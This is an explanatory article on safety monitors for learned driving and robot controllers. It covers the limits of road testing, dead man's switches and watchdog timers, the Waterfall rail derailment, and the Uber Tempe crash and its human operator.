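# Automatic safety monitors for learned navigation and control systems

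## What is a safety monitor, and what would it mean to bound a failure?

A safety monitor is a mechanism that watches a machine, or whatever controls it, and can trigger a protective action independently of the controller. Railways have long used a simple one that applies the brakes if the driver releases a handle or pedal. Computer engineers have built many others, under names such as safety kernel, safety bag and emergency layer. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) treats these as one kind of device.

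Interest in safety monitors has grown with the spread of learned controllers. A learned controller is software, usually a neural network, that decides where a vehicle or robot goes or how it moves, and that gets its behaviour from training data instead of rules written by an engineer. Such software now steers cars, drones and robots, and nobody can fully verify it. A monitor is a second, simpler mechanism that runs beside the controller and is meant to limit the harm when the controller fails.

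Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 miles per hour) towards a car that has stopped in its lane. Cameras and laser scanners feed a neural network that lists the objects ahead, and other software turns the list into steering and braking commands many times a second. If the brakes take half a second to take effect and then slow the car by 6 metres per second every second, the car travels 7.5 metres before it starts to slow and another 18.75 metres before it stops, a little over 26 metres in total. To prevent the collision by braking, a monitor has to act before the gap gets that small, while the car is still in what engineers call a recoverable state.

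### Why testing is not enough

The obvious way to test whether the controller can be trusted is to drive it and count the crashes. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how many miles that would take. Let R be the probability that the car completes one mile without a failure. If it drives n miles without a failure, an analyst can claim a reliability of at least R with confidence C = 1 − Rⁿ, which gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R). American drivers at the time caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show at 95% confidence that a driverless fleet does no worse, the fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death. Estimating its death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because the analyst has to wait for some 96 deaths. Injuries are much more common, so showing that the fleet causes no more of them than human drivers do would take only a few million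 injury-free miles.

Fleet mileage has since reached about the smaller number, 275 million miles. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five American metropolitan areas, had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. But the test requires 275 million miles without a death, and a news report, *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026), describes a fatal crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and was then struck by another vehicle. Kalra and Paddock's method counts deaths regardless of fault, and one death raises the requirement to roughly 435 million miles. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on fatalities.

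The miles also come from many versions of the software. Waymo reasonably pools them because splitting them would weaken the statistics, but the total then describes a series of controllers rather than the latest one. Its comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, in cities with little snow. In May 2026 the company paused its freeway service to fix how the cars behaved near construction sites, although federal data showed no such incident in Phoenix. A fault can therefore be serious enough to stop a service without appearing in the local crash record.

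The road data are still useful. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, made its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, excluding collisions too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police. *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (TechSpot, 2026) gives the result as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. These are strong results for common crashes, but they don't show how the controller behaves in rare ones.

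More driving would not solve the deeper problem, which comes from how learned software is made. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a network trained on examples has no proper specification. Nobody wrote down what counts as a pedestrian, so engineers have no definition to check the network against. There are too many possible camera images to test, and engineers struggle to trace why the network gave a particular answer. Networks also give wrong answers with high confidence, so the network's own confidence score is a poor alarm.

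Regulators have drawn a similar lesson about relying on tests. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the regulation takes a safety-case approach, in which the manufacturer has to argue from evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. UN News (2026) adds that manufacturers must keep monitoring performance after deployment. This kind of monitoring means collecting data on a fleet over months, whereas an onboard monitor has a second or two to stop one car.

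### What an outside observer could see go wrong

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between a fault, an error and a failure. A fault is the cause, an error is the part of the system's state that is wrong as a result, and a failure is the moment when the system's service departs from correct service. Suppose a network's training data contained no overturned trucks. That gap is a fault, and it can lie dormant for years. If the network then leaves an overturned truck in the lane off its list of objects, that omission is an error. The controller's command to carry on at 15 metres per second is a failure. A monitor has to interrupt this sequence at some point before the crash.

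The most useful question when choosing a monitor is what someone outside the controller could observe when it fails. In the simplest case, output stops. The controller may go silent or repeat its last command forever, and Avižienis and colleagues class both as a halt. Output may also arrive late. If a correct braking command is delayed by one second, a vehicle moving at 15 metres per second travels another 15 metres before it starts to brake.

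A failure is harder to spot when the output arrives on time and in the right format but is wrong. The network may list a stopped car correctly, and the planning software may still command a gentle acceleration. The error can also start earlier, in perception. If the controller fails to list the car or places it in the next lane, it may issue a command that would be appropriate only if the list were accurate.

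Finally, the controller may do exactly what it was trained to do, even when that is wrong. For example, a controller that learned to steer around stopped vehicles may do so at the scene of an accident, where people are standing in the lane beside the stopped vehicle. No component has broken, but Avižienis and colleagues still count this as a failure because their definition includes cases where the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. Such cases are especially hard to rule out with a learned controller because training examples replace much of the specification.

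An observer who sees only the controller's commands cannot tell a bad decision from a missed object or a badly chosen goal, because in each case the command arrives on time, has the correct form, and keeps the car moving. To tell them apart, the observer also needs the controller's list of objects and another view of the road.

### Three families of monitor

Some monitors, such as the dead man's switch and systems that track a driver's hands or eyes, check that an operator is present. Draft amendments to the UN rules, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, refer to a user's gaze directed to the area relevant to the driving task. These monitors guard against a failure of the person. They help with a software failure only if the person notices it and steps in, and a driverless taxi has no such person on board.

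Other monitors check that the software is running. The standard device is the watchdog timer, which the software must keep resetting and which triggers a protective action if it runs out. The timer is cheap and dependable because it uses no information about roads or cars, but for the same reason it lets through any command that comes on time. Even a frozen controller can go undetected if the part of the program that resets the timer keeps running.

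The remaining family checks whether the controller's commands or perceptions are acceptable. A monitor of this kind is independent of the controller, with its own logic and preferably its own sensors. Ferreira and colleagues describe a simple one for a factory robot that must not run into people. It compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle that a laser detects. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a more elaborate monitor. It predicts where each proposed command would lead over a limited time, and allows the command only if the predicted states are safe and the trip can still be completed. Otherwise it substitutes another action.

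Such checks are useful because they can be much simpler than the system they supervise. Driving well through a city is very hard, but checking that a car has kept enough room to stop takes a few lines of arithmetic, which engineers can verify. The check becomes harder when it depends on what the obstacle is. Ferreira and colleagues consider an emergency brake that should stop the car for a pedestrian but only slow it a little for a moving vehicle. A laser cannot distinguish between the two, and a monitor that stops for every object it detects would make the car close to useless. Camera images can be used to distinguish them, but this takes another neural network, with the same weaknesses as the one being supervised.

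| What goes wrong | Check that an operator is present | Check that software is running | Check of commands or perceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output stops | Does not detect it | Detects it, unless something still resets the timer | Detects it if a missing or frozen command counts as unacceptable |
| Output is late | Does not detect it | Detects it if the delay exceeds the timer | Detects it if the check covers timing |
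| Output is well formed but wrong | Does not detect it | Does not detect it | Detects it where its rules cover the case |
| Controller misperceives the scene | Does not detect it | Does not detect it | Detects it only with other sensors or a test of the perception |
| Trained behaviour is wrong here | Does not detect it | Does not detect it | Detects it only if its rules do not repeat the mistake |

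### What happens after the alarm

Detecting a problem does not protect anyone unless the system also responds to it. The fallback is the action or backup controller that takes over when a monitor intervenes. It is meant to bring the vehicle to a safe state, in which the vehicle can remain without unacceptable risk. Terms vary between documents. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses "minimal risk condition" and gives the example of a stop on the road shoulder, while the draft amendments at GlobalAutoRegs replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

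*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* requires a fallback that ends the trip to reach a safe state within a finite time and to keep the vehicle safe until then. If the car behind the stopped vehicle brakes to a halt in its lane, it avoids one collision but becomes a second stationary obstacle for the traffic behind it. Whether that counts as a safe state depends on the road. The fallback in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* instead slows the car and keeps it in its lane so that the trip can resume if possible, and does not by itself bring the car to a stop.

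Coverage measures the combined effectiveness of a monitor and its fallback. Avižienis and colleagues define it as the probability that a protective technique is effective, given that the errors or faults it is meant to handle have occurred. From here on, coverage means the share of accidents the controller would otherwise cause that the monitor prevents, which is a more informative measure for a vehicle. If a controller left alone would cause 100 accidents and the monitor prevents 90 of them, coverage is 90%. A monitor can detect nearly every error and still have poor coverage if it detects them too late for the brakes to prevent an accident.

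A false alarm is an intervention that wasn't needed. Not every mistake by the controller needs one. If the network mistakes a parked van for a parked truck, the car should do the same thing either way. For this reason, *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), which works through a use case called "Stopped Car Ahead", scores a monitor on the hazardous errors it detects. The paper also counts unnecessary interventions as a loss of availability, the time in which the system can do its job. Availability matters because a monitor could achieve perfect coverage by never letting the car drive.

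### Three meanings of "bound"

When engineers offer to bound a learned controller's failures, they may mean any of three things, and a buyer who confuses these may get much less than expected.

The most ambitious monitors guarantee that the vehicle never enters a certain state. In the running case, the guarantee might be that the gap to the stopped car never falls below vt + v²/2a, where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes take effect and a the deceleration they achieve. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* explains that it is enough to verify at each step that a safe path to a safe state still exists, so a designer need not map out every safe situation in advance. But the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the numbers used. If a wet or icy road halves the deceleration to 3 metres per second squared, the stopping distance grows from about 26 metres to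 45. A monitor that still assumes a dry road will brake when its rule requires, but the vehicle will hit the stopped car at more than 10 metres per second.

An upper limit on the accident rate is a weaker guarantee, because it allows for some accidents. In a famous example from aviation, University of Pisa's *Dependability foundations* cites a design target of 10⁻⁹ for the rate of avionics failures, which engineers customarily count per flight hour. For a car, such a limit would apply to the accident rate over many approaches to a stopped car, without guaranteeing that the next approach will be safe. It carries over to the future only if the roads, weather and software stay like those behind the estimate.

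The third offer is to limit how bad an accident can be. If the monitor reacts late and the brakes engage only 15 metres from the stopped car, a collision is certain, but on a dry road the car hits at 6.7 metres per second instead of 15, with a fifth of the energy. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. A common measure of crash severity for cars is delta-V, the change in a vehicle's velocity during the collision. Waymo reports a delta-V below 1 mile per hour in 41% of the crashes it analysed this way, which exclude crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A limit on severity can fail in those crashes, because a speed that only damages a bumper may badly injure someone on foot.

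None of these bounds implies the others. A car that always keeps its distance from everything ahead can still be hit from behind, and a fleet with very few accidents may have only terrible ones. All of the bounds depend on assumptions about friction and sensor range, about traffic resembling last year's, or about who is likely to be struck. Avižienis and colleagues treat whether such assumptions hold as a separate kind of coverage. In their account, protection falls short when components fail in ways the designers did not assume, or when a common cause defeats two safeguards that were supposed to fail independently. For example, if the road is too slippery for the monitor's braking rule on one approach in a thousand, the guarantee covers the other 999, and somebody has to measure separately how often the slippery approaches end in a crash.

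## What can a dead man's switch or a watchdog timer detect?

The simplest monitors wait for a signal and trigger a protective action if it fails to arrive, without judging what the driver or computer is doing. Engineers can build such a device cheaply and test it almost completely, but it cannot distinguish a healthy operator from anything else that produces the signal. Railways had this problem with pedals long before engineers began supervising neural networks.

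### Pedals and vigilance devices

Dead man's switches spread with electric trams and urban trains, whose drivers often work alone. (A steam locomotive also carried a fireman, who could usually stop the train.) A spring lifts the handle or pedal when the driver lets go, which cuts the power and applies the emergency brakes. But a driver who collapses onto the pedal keeps it down. Some pedals therefore have to be held in a middle position, and pressing too hard stops the train just as letting go does.

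A timed vigilance device requires the driver to do something at intervals. The German version is called Sifa, short for *Sicherheitsfahrschaltung*, or "safety driving circuit". In its common form, the driver holds down a pedal or button and must briefly release it at least every 30 seconds. If the driver does not release it in time, a warning light comes on. If there is still no response, a buzzer sounds for a few seconds, and shortly afterwards the device stops the train.

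The length of the cycle determines how long an unconscious driver can go undetected. If the driver collapses just after pressing the pedal, a 30-second cycle followed by two warnings totalling five seconds lets the train run for 35 seconds before the brakes apply. At 100 kilometres per hour, it covers nearly a kilometre in that time. One variant of Sifa counts distance as well as time. The East German railway introduced another variant after serious accidents in which drivers had fallen asleep and the pedal somehow kept registering them. In this version, a light comes on at random times and distances, and the driver has to press a button to acknowledge it.

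### The Waterfall derailment

On 31 January 2003, a four-car passenger train left Waterfall station, south of Sydney, with 47 passengers and two crew. About two kilometres further on, it overturned on a curve and hit a rock cutting, killing the driver and six passengers. NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall*, the official safety investigation report, found it highly probable that the driver had become incapacitated soon after leaving the station, with the power at maximum. The curve had a speed limit of 60 kilometres per hour. The train entered it at about 117 kilometres per hour, about 7 above the speed at which it would overturn.

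The driver could operate the train's dead man's system with either a twist handle or a three-position foot pedal. Investigators measured the pedal forces on this train and five others. Setting the pedal took between 83.8 and 95.6 newtons, but it then stayed set until the force fell to between 39.4 and 54.4 newtons, roughly the weight of a four- to six-kilogram object. A leg too light to set the pedal could therefore still keep it set. The specification gave no minimum release force.

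The investigators had three police volunteers feign incapacity in a train simulator to see what an unconscious driver's legs would do. The volunteers had the height and build of the driver, who weighed about 118 kilograms. The investigators then repeated some of the tests on a real train. When people heavier than 110 kilograms sat with both feet well forward, the weight of their legs alone held the pedal in its set position.

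The pedal passed its functional test after the accident. The railway had known about the problem for more than 14 years. An instructor reported in November 1988 that the weight of his legs would hold the pedal, and in 1991 the manufacturer conceded that this was possible in theory for a driver over 115 kilograms. Every 90 days a maintenance engineer checked the pedal, apparently by pressing it until an indicator light came on. This showed only that a person could set the pedal by pressing it deliberately. In another case, the ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, noted that the weight of the lower leg can be enough to hold such a pedal whether or not the driver is conscious.

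Healthy drivers also defeated the pedal, by wedging it down with the stick of a signalling flag. Investigators found wear marks matching such a stick under the driver's desk, and similar marks in all 29 of the other cars they examined. A safeguard that people routinely wedge in place gives less protection than its designers assume, although nothing suggested that the Waterfall driver had done this.

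The other safeguard was a guard at the back of the train, who could have applied the emergency brakes. But nobody had trained him to recognise a speeding train, and he realised something was wrong only when the train didn't brake at the usual place.

The train overturned about 70 seconds after the driver's last probable action, which was applying full power. A study for the separate Special Commission of Inquiry concluded that a vigilance device like those on some other trains in the state would have braked the train in time. The NSW Ministry of Transport agreed that such a device could have prevented the accident, but warned that on another stretch of track a train might reach overturning speed before even the shortest vigilance cycle had finished.

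One of the Special Commission's 177 recommendations was to fit every train with at least two independent engineering defences against an incapacitated driver. ONRSR, the national rail regulator, lists it as implemented in *Status of Waterfall rail accident recommendations* (2018). Sydney's trains now have a vigilance timer that restarts whenever the driver uses certain controls. If the driver uses none of them for a while, a lamp flashes and a buzzer sounds, and the driver has to press a button to prevent an emergency stop. Another recommendation was automatic train protection, which checks the train's speed against what the track and signals allow. ONRSR still listed it as open in 2018, with a target date of May 2021. Such a system could brake a speeding train even if the driver were awake and responding to the vigilance timer's warnings on time.

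Speed checks can fail to prevent low-speed collisions. A train with a fatigued driver ran into the buffer stops at London Bridge station, and none of its protection systems intervened. The system covering the approach to the buffers acts only above a set speed, and the train was travelling below it.

### From pedals to watchdog timers

A watchdog timer applies the principle of a dead man's switch to a computer. The software must keep restarting the timer, just as a driver must keep a foot on the pedal. Typical timeouts range from ten milliseconds to a minute or more.

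On many devices, the watchdog timer just reboots the computer when it detects a fault. This is of limited use in a moving car, because no software is steering during the reboot. A two-stage timer first puts the outputs in a safe state, for example by switching off a motor, and reboots the computer only if the fault persists.

A stuck program can keep restarting a basic timer if its loop includes the restart instruction. A *windowed* timer catches some of these loops by accepting a restart only within a set period. If the controller should complete one cycle every 100 milliseconds, the window might open 80 milliseconds after the last restart and close at 120. The timer would then trigger if a loop tried to restart it every two milliseconds, or if no restart came before the window closed.

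A question-and-answer watchdog makes the signal harder to produce by accident. A separate chip sends the main processor a number, and the processor has to run test calculations on it and return the correct result in time. A stuck loop will almost never do this. The test also catches some processors that still run but calculate wrongly, provided the damage affects the circuits that the test uses.

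Software can also keep running but skip a step. Suppose a controller should read the cameras, run the neural network and send a steering command in each cycle. If a fault makes it skip reading the cameras, the network will keep analysing an old image and the commands will keep arriving on time. To catch this, engineers have each step record that it has run. At the end of the cycle, a checking routine, ideally on a separate chip, compares these records with the permitted order and restarts the timer only if they match.

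When several computers share the driving, each can send the others a short message, called a heartbeat, at fixed intervals. The message usually includes a counter so that a receiver can tell a new heartbeat from an old one repeated by a faulty network device. If heartbeats are due every 50 milliseconds and the receiver acts after three are missing, it takes about 150 milliseconds to react to a computer that has stopped sending. Acting after the first missing heartbeat would be faster, but every lost message would cause a false alarm.

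A missing heartbeat is also ambiguous, because the sender may have failed or the cable may have come loose. If two healthy computers lose contact, both may try to take over the steering. Designers have to decide in advance which one will steer.

### Why the timer has to be separate

A watchdog protects against a fault only if it keeps working when that fault occurs. Digital timers count the ticks of a clock circuit. If the timer and the processor share a clock and it stops, the software and the countdown both freeze, so the alarm doesn't go off. A timer with its own clock would keep counting and trigger the alarm.

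A drop in voltage that crashes the processor can also disable a watchdog on the same supply. Engineers can give the watchdog its own supply, and they can design the circuit so that the brakes engage unless the watchdog actively holds them off. The vehicle then stops if the watchdog fails, though this design also causes some unnecessary stops.

The most easily overlooked dependency is the timer's connection to the brakes. If the timer reports a timeout by sending a message to the main computer, and that computer has hung, the brakes won't be applied. The timer needs its own connection to the brakes or to a backup controller that can use them. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), a guide to the car industry's main standard for electronic safety, ISO 26262, notes that complete separation can be difficult. An industrial plant can have a separate protection system for its safety functions,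 but this isn't always possible in a car, because the vehicle's safety depends on how its control systems behave.

### Fitting detection and reaction into the time available

Even a perfectly independent watchdog is useless if it acts too late. ISO 26262 sets the deadline with a quantity called the fault-tolerant time interval. Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024), in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, give the standard's definition: the minimum time from the occurrence of a fault in an electrical or electronic system to the possible occurrence of a hazardous event. The monitor has to detect the fault and the fallback has to react within that interval:

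detection time + reaction time ≤ fault-tolerant time interval

At Waterfall the interval was about 70 seconds. On the road it may be less than one.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and its watchdog has a timeout of 500 milliseconds. If the controller freezes just after restarting the timer, the car covers 10 metres before the watchdog reacts. If the brakes then need half a second to take effect, it covers another 10. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, it needs a further 33 metres to stop, for a total of 53. If there was a stopped car 50 metres ahead when the controller froze, the moving car hits it at about 6 metres per second.

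To prevent that collision, the brakes have to be working by the time the gap has shrunk to 33 metres, 0.83 seconds after the freeze. If the hazardous event is the moment the car passes that point, those 0.83 seconds are the fault-tolerant time interval. The timeout and the brake delay together take one second, so the design fails. With a timeout of 300 milliseconds they take 0.8 seconds, and the car stops with less than a metre to spare. But if the software sometimes needs 350 milliseconds to process a busy street, the shorter timeout will also brake the car hard when nothing is wrong, which can itself be dangerous.

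The calculation depends on when the danger is taken to begin. Using the moment of impact instead would give a longer interval, but the car might become unable to stop before the interval ends. Jones and colleagues report that engineers can record definitively when a fault occurs, but rely on subjective judgement for when the hazard starts. They propose scoring the danger around a vehicle from 0 to 100, using quantities such as distance, relative speed and road conditions. An engineer injects a fault, measures how long the score takes to cross a threshold, and uses the shortest time found for each hazard as the interval. Someone still has to choose the threshold. The standard also requires engineers to divide the interval appropriately but, according to *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019), gives very little guidance on how to do so.

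With a learned controller, the start of the interval is also uncertain. A processor that freezes fails at a definite moment, but a gap in a network's training data exists before the car leaves the factory. The useful starting point for a monitor is the first wrong output, which a timer cannot detect.

### When a drone loses its radio link

A drone's lost-link procedure is a dead man's switch on a radio link. The drone receives regular messages from its ground station, and if they stop for longer than a set time, the flight computer starts a stored routine, such as flying back to the launch point or circling until contact returns. Spacecraft have a similar timer that restarts with every valid command. If it runs out, the spacecraft tries backup equipment until a command gets through. Voyager 2 recovered from the failure of a command receiver this way.

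In August 2010 a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost its control link during a test flight in Maryland. It should then have followed a stored procedure, but it flew about 23 miles and entered restricted airspace around Washington before operators regained contact through another ground station and brought it back. The Navy said a software fault had kept the helicopter from following the procedure. Loss of signal is one of the easiest failures to detect, but detecting it helps only if the software that responds also works.

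This dependence can be worse on a drone flown by a learned controller. Losing the link cuts off the person who might have corrected the controller, and if the same controller flies the return route, the fallback has all the same faults. The procedure also never starts if the link keeps working while the controller flies the drone towards a hillside.

### A wrong command that arrives on time

Dead man's switches and watchdog timers can catch an operator or computer that stops responding, a program that hangs and an output that arrives late. With stronger checks, they can also catch some programs that run too fast, skip steps or calculate incorrectly. Learned controllers run on ordinary computers, which can fail in all of these ways. But a network that misreads the road usually shows none of these symptoms. A typical vision network performs much the same calculations on every image, so it takes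 about the same time whether or not its output is correct.

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second on a straight road and the network mistakes a line of fresh tar for the lane marking. Every 50 milliseconds it issues a command that steers the car to the right and restarts the watchdog timer within the allowed window. The processor answers the watchdog's test questions correctly because its arithmetic is sound, the program steps run in order, and the heartbeat counter goes up by one each time. If the car has 0.85 metres of space beside it in the lane and accelerates sideways at 3 metres per second squared, it crosses the edge of the lane after about 0.75 seconds. By then the controller has sent about 15 wrong commands, all on time, so a shorter timeout would make no difference.

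The guide to ISO 26262 has a related limit on its scope. It covers only hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour, and excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing has malfunctioned. A network that follows its training and steers out of the lane arguably falls outside that scope.

Engineers can set the timer to restart only if the command itself passes a test, so that the timer runs out when the test fails. The protection then comes from the test, and the timer only passes on the result.

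## Where does the comparison with human attention break down?

A vigilance device detects only that someone pressed a button, but railways use it as evidence that the train is in good hands. The reasoning is that a driver who responds is conscious, and that a conscious driver who has passed the railway's training is probably competent. How much a response is worth as evidence depends on how often unfit drivers respond too:

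odds of being unfit after a response = odds before × P(response if unfit) / P(response if fit)

Suppose one train driver in 1,000 is unfit to drive at a given moment. A fit driver answers the buzzer 99.9% of the time and an unfit one 5% of the time. An answer then lowers the chance that the driver is unfit to about one in 20,000. If unfit drivers answered half the time, the chance would fall only to about one in 2,000. If they answered as often as fit drivers, an answer would provide no information about fitness, and the chance would stay at one in 1,000.

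When a human driver responds to a check, it suggests they are still able to drive, because a driver who loses consciousness can do neither. This inference is less reliable when the driver is half asleep, or awake but thinking about something else.

### What a response shows about a person

American locomotives carry a vigilance timer called an alerter, much like Sydney's. According to ISHN, an industrial safety magazine, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, found that some of the inputs that reset the alerter do not necessarily show that the driver is still engaged. In the extreme case, which railway researchers call an "alerter nap", a drowsy driver resets the device by habit. Researchers have discussed alerter naps in connection with a collision between two freight trains at Macdona, Texas, just after five in the morning in 2004.

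It's unclear how often drivers reset an alerter by reflex without becoming more aware. After another collision, at Anding, Mississippi, investigators said that an alerter would have gone off four or five times on a train that lacked one, in the four minutes after it passed a warning signal. They doubted that the driver could have reset it that often by reflex without becoming more aware. The Federal Railroad Administration (2024), the American rail regulator, funded a simulator study of whether drivers respond less to an alarm that sounds too often. The researchers did not observe this, but they ran only short pilot studies with a few drivers, which is weak evidence about years of night shifts.

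Cars with partial automation have the same problem. They steer and keep their distance from the car ahead, but the driver has to supervise. Some check on the driver by sensing steering-wheel movements, and others point a camera at the driver's face. AAA, the American motoring organisation, tested four cars on a California highway. When the driver looked down with both hands off the wheel, the camera systems warned the driver about 50 seconds sooner than the steering-wheel systems. At 30 metres per second, a car travels a kilometre and a half in that time. According to Autoblog (2022), the cars with cameras, a Cadillac and a Subaru, took less than 10 seconds on average to warn the driver.

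AAA tested only two cars of each kind, so some of the gap may come from how long each manufacturer chose to wait before warning the driver. Still, a camera comes closer to measuring attention than a check for hands on the wheel does. Drivers can also fool a camera. AAA's test drivers used no tools or props, and Autoblog reports that they deceived all four systems for dangerous lengths of time. Kazmierczak (2022), presenting AAA's results in *Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems*, adds that neither kind of system switched the assistance off when the driver kept ignoring the road.

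Railways are now considering such cameras. The Federal Railroad Administration (2026) had the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute choose systems to test in a locomotive cab, but warns that designs for cars may need changes to suit a train driver's work. Even a perfect eye tracker would show only where the driver was looking, and a driver can look straight at a red signal without noticing it.

### The same inference applied to software

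Human drivers become less alert during long, monotonous work, which is one reason to limit their hours and keep checking on them. A learned controller doesn't tire, and if its software stays the same, it should give the same output for the same image after ten hours as after ten minutes. Its performance can still decline over time because lenses get dirty, sensors drift out of alignment and some programs slowly use up the computer's memory, but engineers can test for those faults directly. The controller's own mistakes depend mostly on what is in front of the car, so a few minutes in an unfamiliar kind of street may be riskier than a long day on a familiar route.

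A response from the software also doesn't show that it is competent. In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the car hit her, but never classified her as a pedestrian. It reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Software like this responds as often when it is wrong as when it is right, so in the formula above its responses don't change the odds.

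A simple test is better evidence about a human driver than about a network. A train driver alert enough to notice a warning lamp is probably alert enough to notice a signal, because the same wakefulness supports everything the driver does. Networks have no equivalent general state. A monitor could show the network a stored image of a pedestrian every few seconds and check that the network finds her. That would catch a damaged network, but a correct answer would be evidence mainly about similar images. A network that finds every pedestrian on a marked crossing may still miss a person pushing a bicycle somewhere else.

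Confused people often show it by slowing down or hesitating. A network may assign high confidence to a wrong answer, so engineers look for other measures of its uncertainty. In Tempe, the software's classification of the woman kept changing, which was a visible sign of trouble. But the software treated each change as a new object and discarded its record of where she had been.

Another difference is that cars running the same program share its flaws. Suppose 1,000 drivers each meet a pedestrian in an unusual place, and each independently has a 1% chance of missing her. About ten will miss her. Now suppose 1,000 cars run the same program, and there is a 1% chance that the program cannot recognise such a pedestrian at all. The expected number of misses is still ten, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000. Uber's other test cars of the same model were running the same software as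 the car that crashed, and the software's design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

Human lapses aren't entirely independent of each other either, because night shifts and dull work affect everyone who does them. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 of its test operators breaking its ban on mobile phones, although managers seldom checked the videos. Shared software also has an advantage over human drivers, whose inattention can't be fixed with an update, since one correction can repair every car. After the crash, Uber changed its software so that it could predict a pedestrian crossing in the middle of a block.

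The word "attention" adds some confusion, because engineers use it for a calculation inside many modern networks. The calculation determines how much each part of the input contributes to the output. If part i of an image has the score sᵢ, its weight is

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

If three parts of an image score 2, 0 and 0, the first gets about 79% of the weight and the others just under 11% each. The weights always add up to 100%, even when little of that weight falls on the part of the image that matters. Because the total doesn't drop when the network "stops paying attention", a monitor cannot use these weights as it would use a driver's drooping eyelids.

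### A person watching the machine

Uber's test cars reversed the arrangement by having a person monitor the software. The operator had to watch the road with hands hovering above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. This has some merit, because a person is unlikely to mistake a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle. The table compares the software's record of the last six seconds with the video of the operator, both from the NTSB's report.

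| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Had not yet detected the pedestrian | Looked down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detected her by radar and classified her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other", and predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Classified her as a bicycle, first standing still and then moving along the next lane | Looking down |
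| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, and began a one-second delay before any emergency braking | Looked up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Ended the delay, sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gave up control | Began to steer |

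Uber had built a one-second braking delay into the software because it was worried about false alarms. The delay applied when avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a very sudden onset of braking. During that second, the software checked the hazard and waited for the operator to act, but it did not warn the operator that the delay had begun. If the car could still avoid a crash after the delay, it would brake as hard as its limits allowed. Otherwise, it would only sound an alert and slow down gradually.

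The car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian 1.2 seconds before impact, travelling at 19 metres per second. If it had braked at 7 metres per second squared from then on, it would have hit her at about 8 metres per second instead of 17, with roughly a fifth of the energy. But the software also allowed braking to increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Full braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach, longer than the time left, so removing the delay alone would have helped only a little. Uber later removed the delay, allowed braking to build up four times as fast, and let the car brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe.

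Some of these faults lay in the system's design rules, such as discarding an object's history when its classification changed, so the crash was not purely a network failure. The difference didn't matter to the operator, because either kind of fault leaves a person only a moment to notice that the car isn't slowing down.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and begin responding in time to prevent the crash. The actual operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She had spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the centre console, and she looked down 23 times in the nearly three minutes before the crash.

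The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash, but it also cited decades of research showing that people monitor automation badly, and do worse when it seldom fails. The operator had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. A better controller can therefore make the person monitoring it less attentive, and a company that assumes both will perform at their best will overestimate its protection.

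Less capable automation has a similar effect. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes drivers using adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead. Those who drove a Range Rover Evoque were more likely to look at or pick up a phone with the system on than when driving manually, and this became substantially more likely as they got used to the system. They did not text more often as they got used to it, though.

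A machine could have monitored the operator. The car had a camera facing her, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings and no system analysed them during the drive. Her glance away from the road before the crash lasted about five seconds. Even the better systems in AAA's test could take nearly 10 seconds to warn a driver, so one of them might not have interrupted that glance. It would probably have warned her 23 minutes earlier, when she looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. Uber has since installed a camera system that alerts both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

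### How long people need to take over

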